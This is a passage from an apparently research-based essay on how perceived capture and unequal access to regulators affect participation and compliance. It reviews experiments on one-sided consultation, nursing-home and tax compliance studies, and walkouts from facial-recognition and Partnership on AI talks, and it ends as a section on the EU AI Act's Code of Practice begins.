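*Public Pressure*, a chapter of the same dissertation on American rulemaking, describes how wider participation may "merely legitimize" the demands of interest groups that already dominate rulemaking, if those groups mobilise the public to create a misleading impression of broad support. MacCoun similarly worries that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as an inexpensive way to co-opt people. In one lawsuit, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff still wanted her day in court. The judge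 put on a robe, sat her on the witness chair in an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, and she then accepted the settlement.

To add this worry to the worked example, suppose the original group loses 5 in standing with its members whenever it takes part and the result goes against it. Before any closed meeting, the expected loss is about 4.2, which reduces the benefit of commenting from 16.4 to 12.2, just above the cost of 12. After one closed meeting, the benefit falls to 7.9, so the group now leaves after one report instead of two.

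This explanation has the weakest evidence of those considered here. *Public Pressure* and MacCoun show how participation can serve someone else's purposes, but they don't show that organisations stay away because they fear this. A group can also protect its reputation by publishing its objections, and staying away is itself risky because officials can say that the group had its chance to speak.

### From suspicion to real capture

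In the table, the poorer group drops out first. Commenting takes about the same work for everyone, but a small firm gives up more when its only engineer spends a week on it than a company with thirty lawyers does when one of them spends a week. *Conclusion*, the dissertation's final chapter, finds that a few large advocacy organisations already mobilise almost all public participation in US rulemaking, partly because smaller ones lack the resources to lobby.

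Large firms may react to the same news in the opposite way. Suppose a large firm's comment has a 0.20 chance of success under a neutral regulator and a 0.40 chance under one that favours large firms, and success is again worth 100. As the firm's estimate of the probability that the regulator favours large firms rises from 0.20 to 0.69, its expected benefit from commenting rises from 24 to 33.8. Two newspaper stories that drive a small rival away would therefore give the large firm more reason to take part. A larger share of the comments would then come from large firms, even if officials read every comment fairly.

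That tilt would matter because comments can change rules. *Sweet-talking the fourth branch*, a study of 1,444 interest-group comments on forty US federal rules, concludes that groups that comment can often change the outcome. The result may partly reflect groups choosing to comment where they expect to win, as *Policy Influence* suggests about public campaigns. A study summarised on the LSE blog (2016) found that environmental regulation was much less stringent where American agencies were more open to public participation, as one would expect if industry participates most. The effect of giving businesses and environmental groups access to the political officials who review rules depended on who was better organised. Compliance costs were higher where the environmental movement was stronger and lower where manufacturing groups were stronger.

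A neutral regulator could become captured partly because people wrongly believed it already was. Small firms and consumer groups would stop participating, officials would hear mainly from large firms, and the next rule would suit those firms better. That rule would make observers more suspicious, and more groups would leave. Large firms that keep pressing their case after their opponents have gone might meet even Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture, which requires intent.

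*Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Tyler and Sacks, 2012) describes a similar process in the opposite direction, in which a government that people consider legitimate can expect them to take part in voluntary activities as well as pay taxes. Levi calls this a "virtuous circle", because cooperation increases what the government can do, which brings it more legitimacy. The researchers found supporting evidence in African opinion surveys, but the surveys measured willingness to pay tax, not payment. Reversing this process to explain how perceived capture reduces participation is a further inference, and the studies of American rulemaking each support only one step of it.

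Officials can also interrupt the process if they notice that small firms have stopped replying. They can telephone the firms, commission independent tests or give less weight to arguments that nobody has challenged. The departures may also slow the process. When most small firms have left, one that remains may be the only source of a particular fact, which gives its comment a better chance of influencing a neutral regulator.

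### When suspicion brings people in

Distrust can also make people more active. In 1968 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that people are most likely to take political action when they distrust the authorities but believe they can make a difference. *Putting out Fire with Gasoline* (2013) supports this idea, finding that people with low trust and high confidence in themselves were more likely to protest, while those high in both preferred conventional activities.

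*A Comparative Analysis of the Relation between Political Trust and Forms of Political Participation* (Hooghe and Marien, 2012) found a similar division in a 2006 survey of 25 European countries. People who trusted political institutions were more likely to vote, work for a party or contact officials. Those who distrusted them were more likely to sign petitions, boycott products or demonstrate. Gamson's idea would predict a stronger link between distrust and protest among people who were confident they understood politics, but the study did not find one.

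A larger body of evidence gives less reason to expect distrust to mobilise people. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, combined 61 studies and found a small positive correlation between trust and turnout (0.06) and essentially none between trust and informal participation such as protest (0.01). Devine concludes that people who lose trust are more likely to withdraw from politics than to become active critics. But an average near zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. About three-quarters of the data also came from surveys at a single point in time, which cannot show whether distrust came before the behaviour.

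These studies are about citizens and politics in general, and the closest any of them comes to measuring responses to a regulator's consultation is measuring contact with officials. On that measure, suspicion seems to reduce participation. Even where distrust mobilises people, a regulator gains little of the evidence it needs. A campaign group that responds to a closed meeting with a petition instead of evidence shows officials that people are angry, but doesn't explain why a proposed safety test fails on a particular product.

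Some companies will instead respond to the newspaper story by asking for private meetings of their own. That would also raise participation, but it might not be in good faith. A firm that believes access decides the outcome has reason to spend its money on lobbyists instead of better evidence.

Officials may try to win back the doubters by holding another consultation, and this usually helps. MacCoun describes a large body of research showing that people who have a say are more satisfied, even when they lose. But in the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues identified an exception, which researchers call the "frustration effect". People who have their say, get a bad result and then learn that others also consider the result unfair can end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say, so a consultation that looks like a sham can be worse than not holding one.

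Folger's later work suggests why. In MacCoun's summary, people are most discontented when a decision is poorly justified and they can easily imagine a better one. Both conditions can arise in a consultation. Suppose a consumer group asks for a reporting duty, sees it in the second draft and finds it missing from the third, with no explanation. The group can easily imagine a better decision because it has already read one in the second draft. If it then learns that the large firms met officials between the two drafts, it has a ready explanation for the loss, whether or not the meeting caused it.

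## What do experiments show about unequal access?

In the private meeting example, a small firm's owner loses faith in the regulator after reading whom officials met. Researchers can test this reaction by describing the same decision to many people, changing only whom the officials consulted, and comparing the answers. Because they assign the versions at random, a consistent difference between groups should come from the description, not from readers' politics or general cynicism. In most of these experiments, people disliked one-sided consultation but didn't rate it below no consultation at all. The description of who was consulted also affected their opinion of the process more than their opinion of the decision.

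### A ban on plastic packaging

The experiment closest to a regulator's work took place in Belgium. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) wrote five versions of a newspaper article about the European Environment Agency, an EU body that mainly provides information. In each version, the agency proposed to require organic packaging for all food. This would reduce plastic pollution and greenhouse gas emissions, but would cost companies money and could raise prices for shoppers. Participants learned afterwards that the proposal was fictitious.

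The versions differed in whom the agency had consulted: nobody, an advisory committee of business groups, one of citizen groups, one with both, or anyone who wished to reply to an online consultation. The participants were 2,138 members of a university's survey panel and 228 leaders of companies that the ban would affect, such as food processors, packaging firms, shops and restaurants. They rated how good and how fair the decision-making had been, and how fairly they felt it had treated them. The table shows the average acceptance of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

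| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee with both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone, online | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens viewed an agency that consulted only businesses no more favorably than one that consulted nobody. They viewed an agency more favorably when it consulted a committee of citizen groups, and most favorably when the committee included both businesses and citizen groups.

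Beyers and Arras expected company leaders to favour a committee of business groups over one of citizen groups. The leaders did rate the business committee higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Like citizens, they rated the mixed committee highest. Beyers and Arras suggest that companies may like a balanced committee, provided it includes business, because it prevents the impression that business dominates. Some leaders, perhaps those who ran restaurants or small shops, may also have doubted that business associations would speak for them, but the experiment did not test this.

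The results for company leaders are much less certain than those for citizens, because only 4.4% of the companies that Beyers and Arras approached took part and each version had only 40 to 49 readers. Only the mixed committee and the online consultation did clearly better than consulting nobody. The mixed committee's lead over the business committee was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

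Beyers and Arras had also expected the open consultation to do best, since anyone could join it. Citizens instead rated the mixed committee significantly higher, even though only invited groups could attend. They seem to have objected to one-sidedness more than to restricted access. However, they had read in the article who sat on the committee, whereas outsiders often don't know who attends a private meeting. Belgians are also used to policies that business and other groups negotiate together, and Beyers and Arras warn that people in Britain or the United States might react differently.

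### Outnumbered or left out

A larger experiment included both of those countries. Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, surveyed 9,357 people in the UK, the US and Germany in 2019, with samples that matched each population by age, gender and region. Each person read about two parliamentary decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limiting sugar in drinks. Depending on the version, parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and "cause groups" to a hearing before the decision, more of one than the other, or neither. Cause groups campaign for wider aims, and these were environmental organisations in the car example and consumer organisations in the drinks example.

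Participants then rated how far they agreed that the process was fair, was democratic and took all relevant views into account. On the resulting five-point scale, a hearing with neither side scored 0.95 points lower than a balanced one, a hearing with more business groups 0.49 lower, and a hearing with more cause groups 0.33 lower. Inviting too many business groups therefore removed about half of the gain from a balanced hearing, and inviting too many cause groups removed about a third. A hearing that favoured business still scored 0.45 points higher than one with neither side.

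In Belgium, by contrast, consulting the business committee did not improve citizens' views of the agency. The two results are consistent because the experiments tested different degrees of inequality. In Rasmussen and Reher's experiment, cause groups were outnumbered but present, while in the Belgian one, citizen groups were absent. It seems that consulting keeps part of its benefit when one side is outnumbered, but can lose all of it when that side is excluded.

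Experiments with students at Leiden University in the Netherlands had similar results. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) published three of them, and *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) describes these in detail. The students read about a board that advised the Dutch government on storing carbon dioxide underground. In the first experiment, with 40 students, the board heard from both environmental and industrial organisations or from neither. In the second, with 80 students, it heard from both or from only one. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

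| Whom the board heard | Fairness of the procedure | Trust in the board | Acceptance of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Both | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Neither | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Environmental organisations only | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Industrial organisations only | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The second experiment had no version in which the board heard neither side, but the first did. Students in the second experiment who read about one-sided hearings trusted the board and accepted its advice about as much as students in the first who read that it had heard neither side. However, they rated the procedure as less fair, at 3.0 against 3.6. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

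The Leiden students reacted similarly whichever side the board left out, but Rasmussen and Reher's participants objected more when business had the advantage. The Leiden experiment may have been too small to detect this difference, which was only 0.17 points in Rasmussen and Reher's study of thousands of participants.

Research on climate negotiations provides the main example of a net loss of legitimacy. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found that people wanted environmental organisations and scientific institutions to take part in global climate policy, but not business. According to Rasmussen and Reher's summary, people saw the negotiations as less legitimate when they included only business groups than when they included neither business nor environmental groups. Rasmussen and Reher also mention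 a later experiment by Bernauer and others on cross-border air pollution, in which involving business seemed to reduce legitimacy in Germany and the UK, but the effect was not statistically significant.

People may judge climate talks differently because they expect governments to negotiate with each other, so talks without interest groups seem normal. The starting point does seem to matter, since Bernauer and Gampfer found that people paid more attention to changes in who took part than to fixed arrangements. Legitimacy fell when negotiators excluded civil society and rose when they added it. In China, Bernauer, Gampfer and Meng (2017) found that adding civil society organisations where there had been none raised people's ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. A regulator that stops inviting consumer groups may therefore lose more legitimacy than one that never invited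 them.

The Belgian result also depends on what one-sided access was compared with. In a pilot study, Beyers and Arras gave some people an article that didn't mention consultation, and many complained that they couldn't answer questions about it. The final version instead said that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part. That reflects badly on the agency, so a business committee may look harmless by comparison. In the example of the three firms, the owner either read about the private meeting or read nothing. None of these experiments compares a report of one-sided access with no report, and such a report could do more harm than the comparison with no participation suggests.

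### When the side with fewer seats wins

Rasmussen and Reher tested whether officials who have met mainly with large firms can repair the damage by making a decision that other groups want. They randomly varied which side got the decision it preferred. The scores below are sums of the effects they estimated, in points above or below the score for a balanced hearing whose decision satisfied both sides.

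| Whom parliament invited | Both sides satisfied | Only business satisfied | Only cause groups satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| More business groups | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.53 |
| More cause groups | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Neither | −0.98 | −1.25 | −1.07 |

People rated a balanced hearing that ended with a victory for business (−0.23) higher than one in which business groups had more seats but only the cause groups got their way (−0.53). The cause groups' victory appeared to reduce the penalty for inviting too many business groups by about 0.10, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

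When business groups instead had more seats and were the only side to win, the score fell by 0.13 points more than the separate effects of the two combined, and this time the result was significant. One explanation is that the decision confirmed what people had suspected from seeing who was invited. Even then, the process scored 0.40 points higher than one in which business won the same victory but parliament had invited neither side.

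Other features of a decision can raise people's opinion of the process by almost as much as an unequal hearing lowers it. A process scored 0.43 points higher when 70% of the public supported the decision than when 70% opposed it. By Rasmussen and Reher's estimates, someone strongly in favour of the decision would also rate the process about 0.65 points higher than someone strongly against it. A regulator that holds unbalanced hearings but makes popular rules could therefore get about the same rating as one that holds balanced hearings but makes unpopular rules, though balanced hearings would still have improved its rating.

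### Approving of the process and accepting the decision

Officials may care more about whether people accept their rules than about their own ratings for fairness. Beyers and Arras asked separately about acceptance of the packaging ban itself. Average acceptance was 0.71 among citizens and 0.61 among company leaders, and neither depended significantly on whom the agency had consulted. The ban's popularity may explain part of this, since people who already liked it had little reason to care how the agency had reached it. But some 40% of citizens and 63% of company leaders disapproved of the ban or supported it only weakly.

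People who accepted the procedure also tended to accept the ban. Predicted acceptance of the ban was about half the scale higher among citizens who accepted the procedure most than among those who accepted it least. The link was strongest on the political right. Among the most right-wing citizens, predicted acceptance of the ban was 0.36 for those with a low opinion of the procedure and 0.80 for those with a high opinion, compared with 0.72 and 0.91 on the far left. Beyers and Arras conclude that a procedure people find acceptable makes an unwelcome rule easier to bear.

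Their experimental results give reason to doubt that the procedure caused most of this difference. The mixed committee raised citizens' acceptance of the procedure by 0.17. If each point of that increase raised acceptance of the decision by half a point, acceptance of the ban should have risen by about 0.09. It didn't rise, and with a standard error of 0.02, a rise of that size is unlikely to have gone undetected. Many people who liked the ban probably rated the procedure more favorably as a result, a possibility that Beyers and Arras raise.

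The Leiden experiments are an exception, because the procedure did affect acceptance. Students rated their acceptance of the board's advice about one point higher on the seven-point scale when the board had heard both sides. Their fairness ratings rose more, by 1.7 points in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second.

Terwel argues that people who cannot judge a complex policy themselves ask whether they can trust the decision-maker, and treat fair hearings as a sign of trustworthiness. The students rated their trust in the board before learning what it had advised, so the advice could not have influenced those ratings. Differences in trust statistically accounted for part of the procedure's effect on acceptance. Terwel's explanation resembles Lind and van den Bos's theory that people use fairness to judge an unfamiliar authority, except that the students were only watching how the board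 treated others.

The procedure may have mattered more in Leiden because most people find it harder to form an opinion about storing carbon dioxide underground than about plastic packaging. Another possible reason is that accepting a board's advice is less demanding than accepting a ban that will raise prices. If the difficulty of the subject is the reason, a one-sided process could do more harm to rules for testing AI models, which few people can assess, than to a packaging rule. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

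Ratings of a process are therefore not enough evidence for claims about public support. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) suggests that governments could win more support for ambitious climate policies by involving civil society more. Beyers and Arras point out that neither the 2013 climate study nor the Chinese one tested whether people would accept a costly decision.

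### Who minds most

Whether unequal access looks unfair can depend on how people see the groups involved. Rasmussen and Reher asked their British and American participants how much money different groups had and how well they represented society. Most saw business groups as richer and less representative than environmental and consumer groups. People who saw no such difference were almost indifferent about which side had more seats. Those who saw a very large difference rated a hearing that gave business more seats 0.8 to 1.0 points below one that gave environmental and consumer groups more.

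Ratings also depended on which groups people trusted. *Public opinion towards interest groups* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2024) uses the same survey, so its results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. People who trusted cause groups far more than business groups rated a hearing 0.67 points lower when cause groups had fewer seats than when business groups did. People who trusted business groups far more rated a hearing 0.54 points higher when business groups had more seats than when cause groups did.

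Trust was the only tie to business that had this effect. People who belonged to business organisations, or had donated to or volunteered for them, objected equally to an imbalance in either direction, as did people on the political right. People who were active only in cause groups, and people on the left, clearly objected more when the cause groups had fewer seats. Rasmussen and Reher think people join cause groups because they believe in the cause, and business groups mostly for economic benefits, so being left out offends cause-group members more. This suggests that if a regulator meets mainly with companies, supporters of consumer and environmental groups will react most strongly.

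Knowledge of the subject can also make people more sensitive to unequal access. In the third Leiden experiment, 83 students read about either carbon storage or the Dutch climate. All were then told that the board would hear environmental and industrial organisations. Some were told that it would also survey a sample of the public, and the rest that it would not. Among students who had read about carbon storage, trust in the board was 5.3 with the survey and 4.2 without it. Among those who had read about the climate, the survey made almost no difference (5.1 and 5.0). Terwel suggests that informed people are more aware of how many interests are at stake. If so, a regulator may lose the trust of experts and campaigners, the people most likely to answer its consultations, while the wider public's trust hardly changes.

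### From attitudes to participation

The small firm's owner is in a different position from nearly all of these participants. The experiments compare business with environmental or consumer groups, never large firms with small ones. An owner might see three large firms as fellow businesses that will defend the whole industry, or as competitors that will write the rule to suit themselves. The participants also knew whom officials had heard through an official channel. Someone who reads one newspaper story has to guess who else met with officials, and secrecy may cause resentment that an unbalanced public hearing would not.

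Organisations may also judge consultation differently than citizens do. Beyers and Arras cite a survey of stakeholder organisations by Agné and colleagues, which did not find that consultation made global governance more legitimate. Van Heerebeek and Bursens, in *A Double-Edged Sword?*, plan to use Belgian survey data to compare detailed rules with "goal-based" regulation, which sets objectives and lets companies choose how to meet them. They expect goal-based regulation to need closer cooperation between officials and companies. They think groups representing companies may welcome this, while groups representing the public may find the relationship too close and trust the regulator less. If they are right, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models could be especially open to suspicion because those duties are so general.

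The largest gap in the evidence is on how people's opinion of a process affects whether they take part in it. In the experiments on who gets a hearing, researchers neither asked participants whether they would answer the next consultation nor observed whether they did. Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2018), in *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice*, came closer by studying people's willingness to voice opposition. People were least inclined to object when the process was both fair and transparent. When it was unfair, more transparency did not make them more inclined to speak up. A regulator therefore can't tell from a low number of objections alone whether people are satisfied or have given up.

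## Does perceived unfairness change what organisations and firms do?

Firms that think a regulator is unfair are clearly less satisfied with it, but the evidence that they behave differently is weaker. Few researchers have been able to check firms' conduct against official records. Most have asked firms and taxpayers about their behaviour, or what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

### Nursing homes inspected twice

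In 1987 the Australian government began taking over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) used these inspections to test whether fair treatment improves compliance. Earlier quantitative tests had looked at individuals, not organisations.

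Teams of two or more inspectors visited 410 homes and decided whether each home met each standard. They returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Makkai and Braithwaite then asked the homes' directors how fairly the inspectors had treated them, and tested whether homes with more satisfied directors had improved more between the two visits. The compliance scores were reliable, since independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes again and their scores correlated with the first set at 0.93 or higher.

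Overall fairness did not predict improvement. In the 192 homes with enough data, each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale went with 0.15 more standards met, with a standard error of 0.20. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect, since a five-point difference could plausibly go with anything from about one fewer standard met to nearly three more. Directors' fear of penalties didn't predict improvement either, but praise did. A one-standard-deviation increase in the praise inspectors said they gave went with about 1.5 more standards met.

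Fairness was much more closely related to opinion. It correlated at 0.54 with directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme, while the home's score at the first inspection had almost no correlation with satisfaction (0.01).

One aspect of fairness did predict better compliance: whether directors felt that inspectors had listened to them and that their arguments had influenced the ratings. This fits Thibaut and Walker's theory that people care most about control. But the directors answered after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Makkai and Braithwaite also consider whether inspectors simply gave higher scores to directors who argued with them, but the close agreement between independent inspectors makes this less likely.

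The study provides less evidence about favouritism. Its question on impartiality covered only bias against the director personally, on grounds such as race, sex or age, and 84% of directors had seen none. The questions about consistency were more relevant because they covered whether inspectors treated different homes alike. About 18% of directors thought their own home's ratings were inconsistent with those given to others, but views on consistency did not predict compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite caution that impartiality might matter more in an industry with less respect for its inspectors.

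In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Braithwaite (1994) studied the attitudes of nursing home inspectors in Australia rather than the perceptions of the homes' directors. Compliance improved after visits from teams that believed in "reintegrative shaming" (condemning a fault while still treating the person responsible as a respected member of the community). Compliance fell after visits from teams more inclined to stigmatise. The improvement was greater where the home and the inspectors depended on each other.

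These effects came from personal dealings with officials, and a firm that knows a regulator only from the news may not react the same way. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) gave professionals invented scenarios about a company's conduct in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. Perceptions of fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the regulator. In the example of the three firms, the small firm's owner has only read about a meeting. If this finding holds, the story may lower the owner's opinion of the regulator without changing how far the firm complies. However, the study measured only what people said they would do.

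### Firms that suspect others of influence

Two studies examine more directly whether firms behave differently when they believe others control policy. *Why Pay Our Fair Share* (Mason, Utke and Williams, 2020) uses a World Bank survey of firms in 37 developing countries from 2002 to 2004. Firms evaded more tax when they thought other domestic firms had more influence over the government. Evasion was not linked to the perceived influence of foreign firms, foreign governments or development agencies. One possible reason is that managers see other domestic firms as their closest competitors.

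The survey asked managers what percentage of sales a typical business in their line of work reported for tax, and the researchers assumed that each manager's own firm behaved similarly (*Evading the Taxman*, Chicago Policy Review, 2021). This wording spares managers from admitting a crime. But a manager with a low opinion of other firms might say both that they control the government and that they cheat on their taxes, even if the manager's own firm pays in full. Some of the link could therefore reflect managers' opinions of other firms rather than their own firms' conduct.

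*The Inequality of Influence* (Hellman and Kaufmann, 2002), a preliminary draft, covers about 6,500 firms in 27 countries, nearly all of them moving from communism to a market economy. Managers rated how much influence different groups had on recent laws that affected their business. About 44% rated people or firms with close ties to political leaders as more influential than their own business association, a difference the paper calls "crony bias". Firms that perceived crony bias were less likely to take business disputes to court. They also tended to comply less with tax rules and to bribe more.

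Hellman and Kaufmann expected managers' answers to reflect their general view of the world more than detailed knowledge of how laws are made and who really influenced them, so the measure is close to perceived capture. They also describe how firms that avoid the courts and withhold taxes keep public institutions weak, which makes those institutions easier for influential firms to capture. This process is similar to the one in which small firms withdraw and the regulator hears mainly from large ones.

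But many of the suspicious managers may have been right. Earlier work by Hellman and Kaufmann had found firms in the same region paying bribes to shape laws, and a manager who stays away from a biased court is reacting to the bias itself. Mason and colleagues found no link between tax evasion and the perceived influence of other domestic firms in countries with effective governments or little corruption. This could mean that suspicion does little harm where institutions work well, which would reassure EU regulators, or that the link elsewhere reflected real favouritism.

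### Trust and power in taxation

The psychologist Erich Kirchler's "slippery slope" framework describes two ways for a tax authority to get high compliance. It can earn *trust*, meaning people believe it is benevolent and works for the common good, or it can have *power*, meaning people believe it can detect and punish evasion. Trust should produce voluntary compliance, and power enforced compliance.

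Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*, tested the framework on 14,509 students. Each student read one of four descriptions of an invented country and imagined paying taxes there as a self-employed business owner. The descriptions differed in whether the authorities were trustworthy and whether they were powerful. The students then answered questions on nine-point scales about whether they would pay honestly, whether they would do so from duty or fear, and whether they would evade tax in specific situations, such as by not declaring a cash payment. The table gives the estimated scores for men of average age. Women scored slightly higher on compliance and lower on evasion.

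| Authorities in Varosia | Intended compliance | Voluntary compliance | Enforced compliance | Intended evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low power | 4.86 | 5.48 | 3.70 | 5.86 |
| High trust, low power | 6.29 | 6.33 | 3.77 | 5.30 |
| Low trust, high power | 6.50 | 5.22 | 6.33 | 5.59 |
| High trust, high power | 7.56 | 6.55 | 6.18 | 4.88 |

Trust raised intended compliance by 1.43 points when the authorities were weak and by 1.06 when they were powerful. The effect appeared in all 44 countries. Power had a similar effect in every country except Pakistan, but without trust it slightly reduced voluntary compliance. Trust and power had smaller effects on evasion in specific situations, where trust mattered more.

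These are the stated intentions of students, few of whom had much experience of paying tax, although Batrancea and colleagues point to earlier research in which students and taxpayers reasoned similarly. A bigger problem for questions about capture is that the trustworthy authorities differed from the others in several ways at once. Students were told that these authorities were transparent, gave free advice, cared about citizens' opinions and were trusted by citizens. The experiment therefore can't show how much trust an authority would lose by giving some taxpayers better access than others.

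If regulated firms respond like these students, a powerful regulator that loses their trust can still get them to obey its rules, but its power won't help with consultations and other voluntary participation.

The effect of fair treatment may also depend on what people think of the law. *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) used surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement. In all three areas, fair treatment had more influence on compliance among people who questioned the law's legitimacy than among those who accepted it. People who accept a law may comply however officials treat them. *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (Murphy, 2016) followed tax offenders over time and found that fair treatment was also associated with better self-reported compliance among people who resisted or dismissed authority. If companies behave similarly,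 the AI Office could lose the most compliance by looking unfair to providers that already object to the AI Act.

### Does fairness cause compliance?

People who think an authority is fair may obey it for some other reason. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) updates a challenge that the two criminologists made to policing research in 2017. Surveys regularly find that people who consider the police fair also regard them as legitimate and report obeying the law. In 2017 Nagin and Telep argued that nobody had shown that better treatment by the police causes people to commit fewer crimes. Tom Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies, some from outside policing, were strong enough to justify reform.

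After reviewing the newer studies, Nagin and Telep reached much the same conclusion as before. They found encouraging evidence that training in fair treatment changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing which includes it improves citizens' opinions of the police. Their main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, so a few encounters with officers are unlikely to change those views much. Someone brought up to respect authority might both trust the police and obey the law, whatever the police do. Nagin and Telep rejected Tyler's reading of their argument as a complaint about missing randomised experiments.

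Pooled results suggest that opinion and conduct should be treated separately. Across 64 studies, mostly about the police, perceived fairness had an average correlation of 0.47 with legitimacy but only 0.10 with compliance, or about 1% of the variation in compliance. In the few studies that followed people over time, the correlation with compliance was 0.06. Legitimacy predicted compliance somewhat better, at 0.14 overall and 0.23 over time, so fairness may still affect compliance indirectly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) confirmed the link between fairness and legitimacy with 123 studies and about 200,000 people, but because legitimacy is an attitude, this does not show that fairness changes conduct.

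Part of this challenge applies less to the regulation of companies. Nagin and Telep are most sceptical about violence and theft, because people accept that these are wrong regardless of who enforces the law. A duty to document an AI model doesn't carry the same moral weight, so how willingly a company complies may depend more on who wrote the duty and how. The AI Office is also too new for anyone to have lifelong opinions about it, although companies may already have firm views about EU regulation.

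### Two walkouts

In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, publicly walked out of talks on a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had convened the talks in February 2014 with companies, trade associations and privacy groups. In a joint statement, the nine organisations said that companies should generally need a person's consent before using facial recognition to identify them. They had been unable to get agreement even that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name, and they no longer expected the talks to produce adequate protection.

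The talks continued without them, and in June 2016 the remaining participants published recommendations that encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition but did not require consent.

The second case is the Partnership on AI, a private body that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from it in October 2020. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership continued with other non-profit members, and in 2023 it published guidance on synthetic media and on the safe release of large AI models.

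In both cases, the organisations appear to have left because they thought taking part was futile. They had participated for more than a year and complained mainly that it had achieved little. They were judging the companies from experience, unlike an owner who reads about a private meeting in a newspaper.

Neither case can show whether the organisations were wrong to believe that industry was in control. The facial recognition recommendations left out consent, as the privacy groups had feared, but by then the groups were no longer there to argue for it. If they had stayed, they might have won some version of it, or the companies might have blocked it anyway. The companies' refusal does not show that officials favoured them, since any participant in voluntary talks can refuse to agree. The Partnership is even harder to use as a test, because it is not a regulator and the companies' influence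 was part of its design.

The reasons organisations give for walking out also need some caution. A joint walkout attracts press coverage and puts pressure on legislators, so it can be a tactic as well as a reaction. Organisations that distrust a process may also respond less visibly, by never joining or by staying and saying less, and they rarely issue a statement about either.

### From nursing homes to large AI companies

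A nursing home's director both deals with the inspectors and decides how to run the home. In more than 60% of the firms that Mason and colleagues studied, a few people owned the business, and the person answering the survey was probably its main owner. At a large AI company, however, the lawyers and policy staff who deal with the AI Office seldom test models or decide when to release them, so an official who offends them may have no effect on the engineers' work.

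Organisations can still act on resentment. The head of a US nursing home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that a home's owner who thought a fine was unfair would take the money from the food budget and blame the officials. Legal departments don't necessarily prevent such reactions either. In an American study that Makkai and Braithwaite describe, company representatives in court-ordered arbitration were more willing to accept the award if they thought the procedure was fair. The alternative was a trial, which can cost a company a great deal.

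The small number of companies also limits prediction. A correlation of 0.10 may matter to a tax authority with millions of taxpayers, but it is almost no help in predicting how any one of a handful of AI developers will behave. One chief executive's dislike of regulation could easily outweigh an effect that small.

The largest AI developers are also the kind of firms that a small firm's owner suspects officials of favouring. They might worry that officials favour their rivals, which is the kind of suspicion that Mason and colleagues linked to tax evasion. But the studies of small organisations apply more naturally to small developers and to companies that build products on other companies' models. These firms have fewer lawyers, and their owners are more likely to make the decisions themselves.

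Perceived unfairness could, however, matter more for AI companies than for nursing homes, because regulators depend more on what AI companies choose to disclose. Inspectors could judge a nursing home in an average of six and a half hours, so a resentful director had little chance of hiding poor care. Outsiders can test an AI model too, but much of what officials would want to know is held inside the company, including abandoned safety tests and employees' doubts about the results. Legal departments usually advise against volunteering such information. A company that expects unfair treatment has one more reason to follow that advice, and it can do so without breaking any rule that an inspector could check.

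## What happened when the EU's Code of Practice was drafted?

The AI Office needed technical knowledge from AI companies for the Code, but it also needed outsiders to believe that the companies were not writing their own rules. It first leaned towards drafting in private and opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. About 1,000 participants then joined, but providers also got their own workshops. By the end of April 2025, campaigners, authors, technology companies and a legal scholar had objected to the process, often for opposite reasons.

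### Who could attend what

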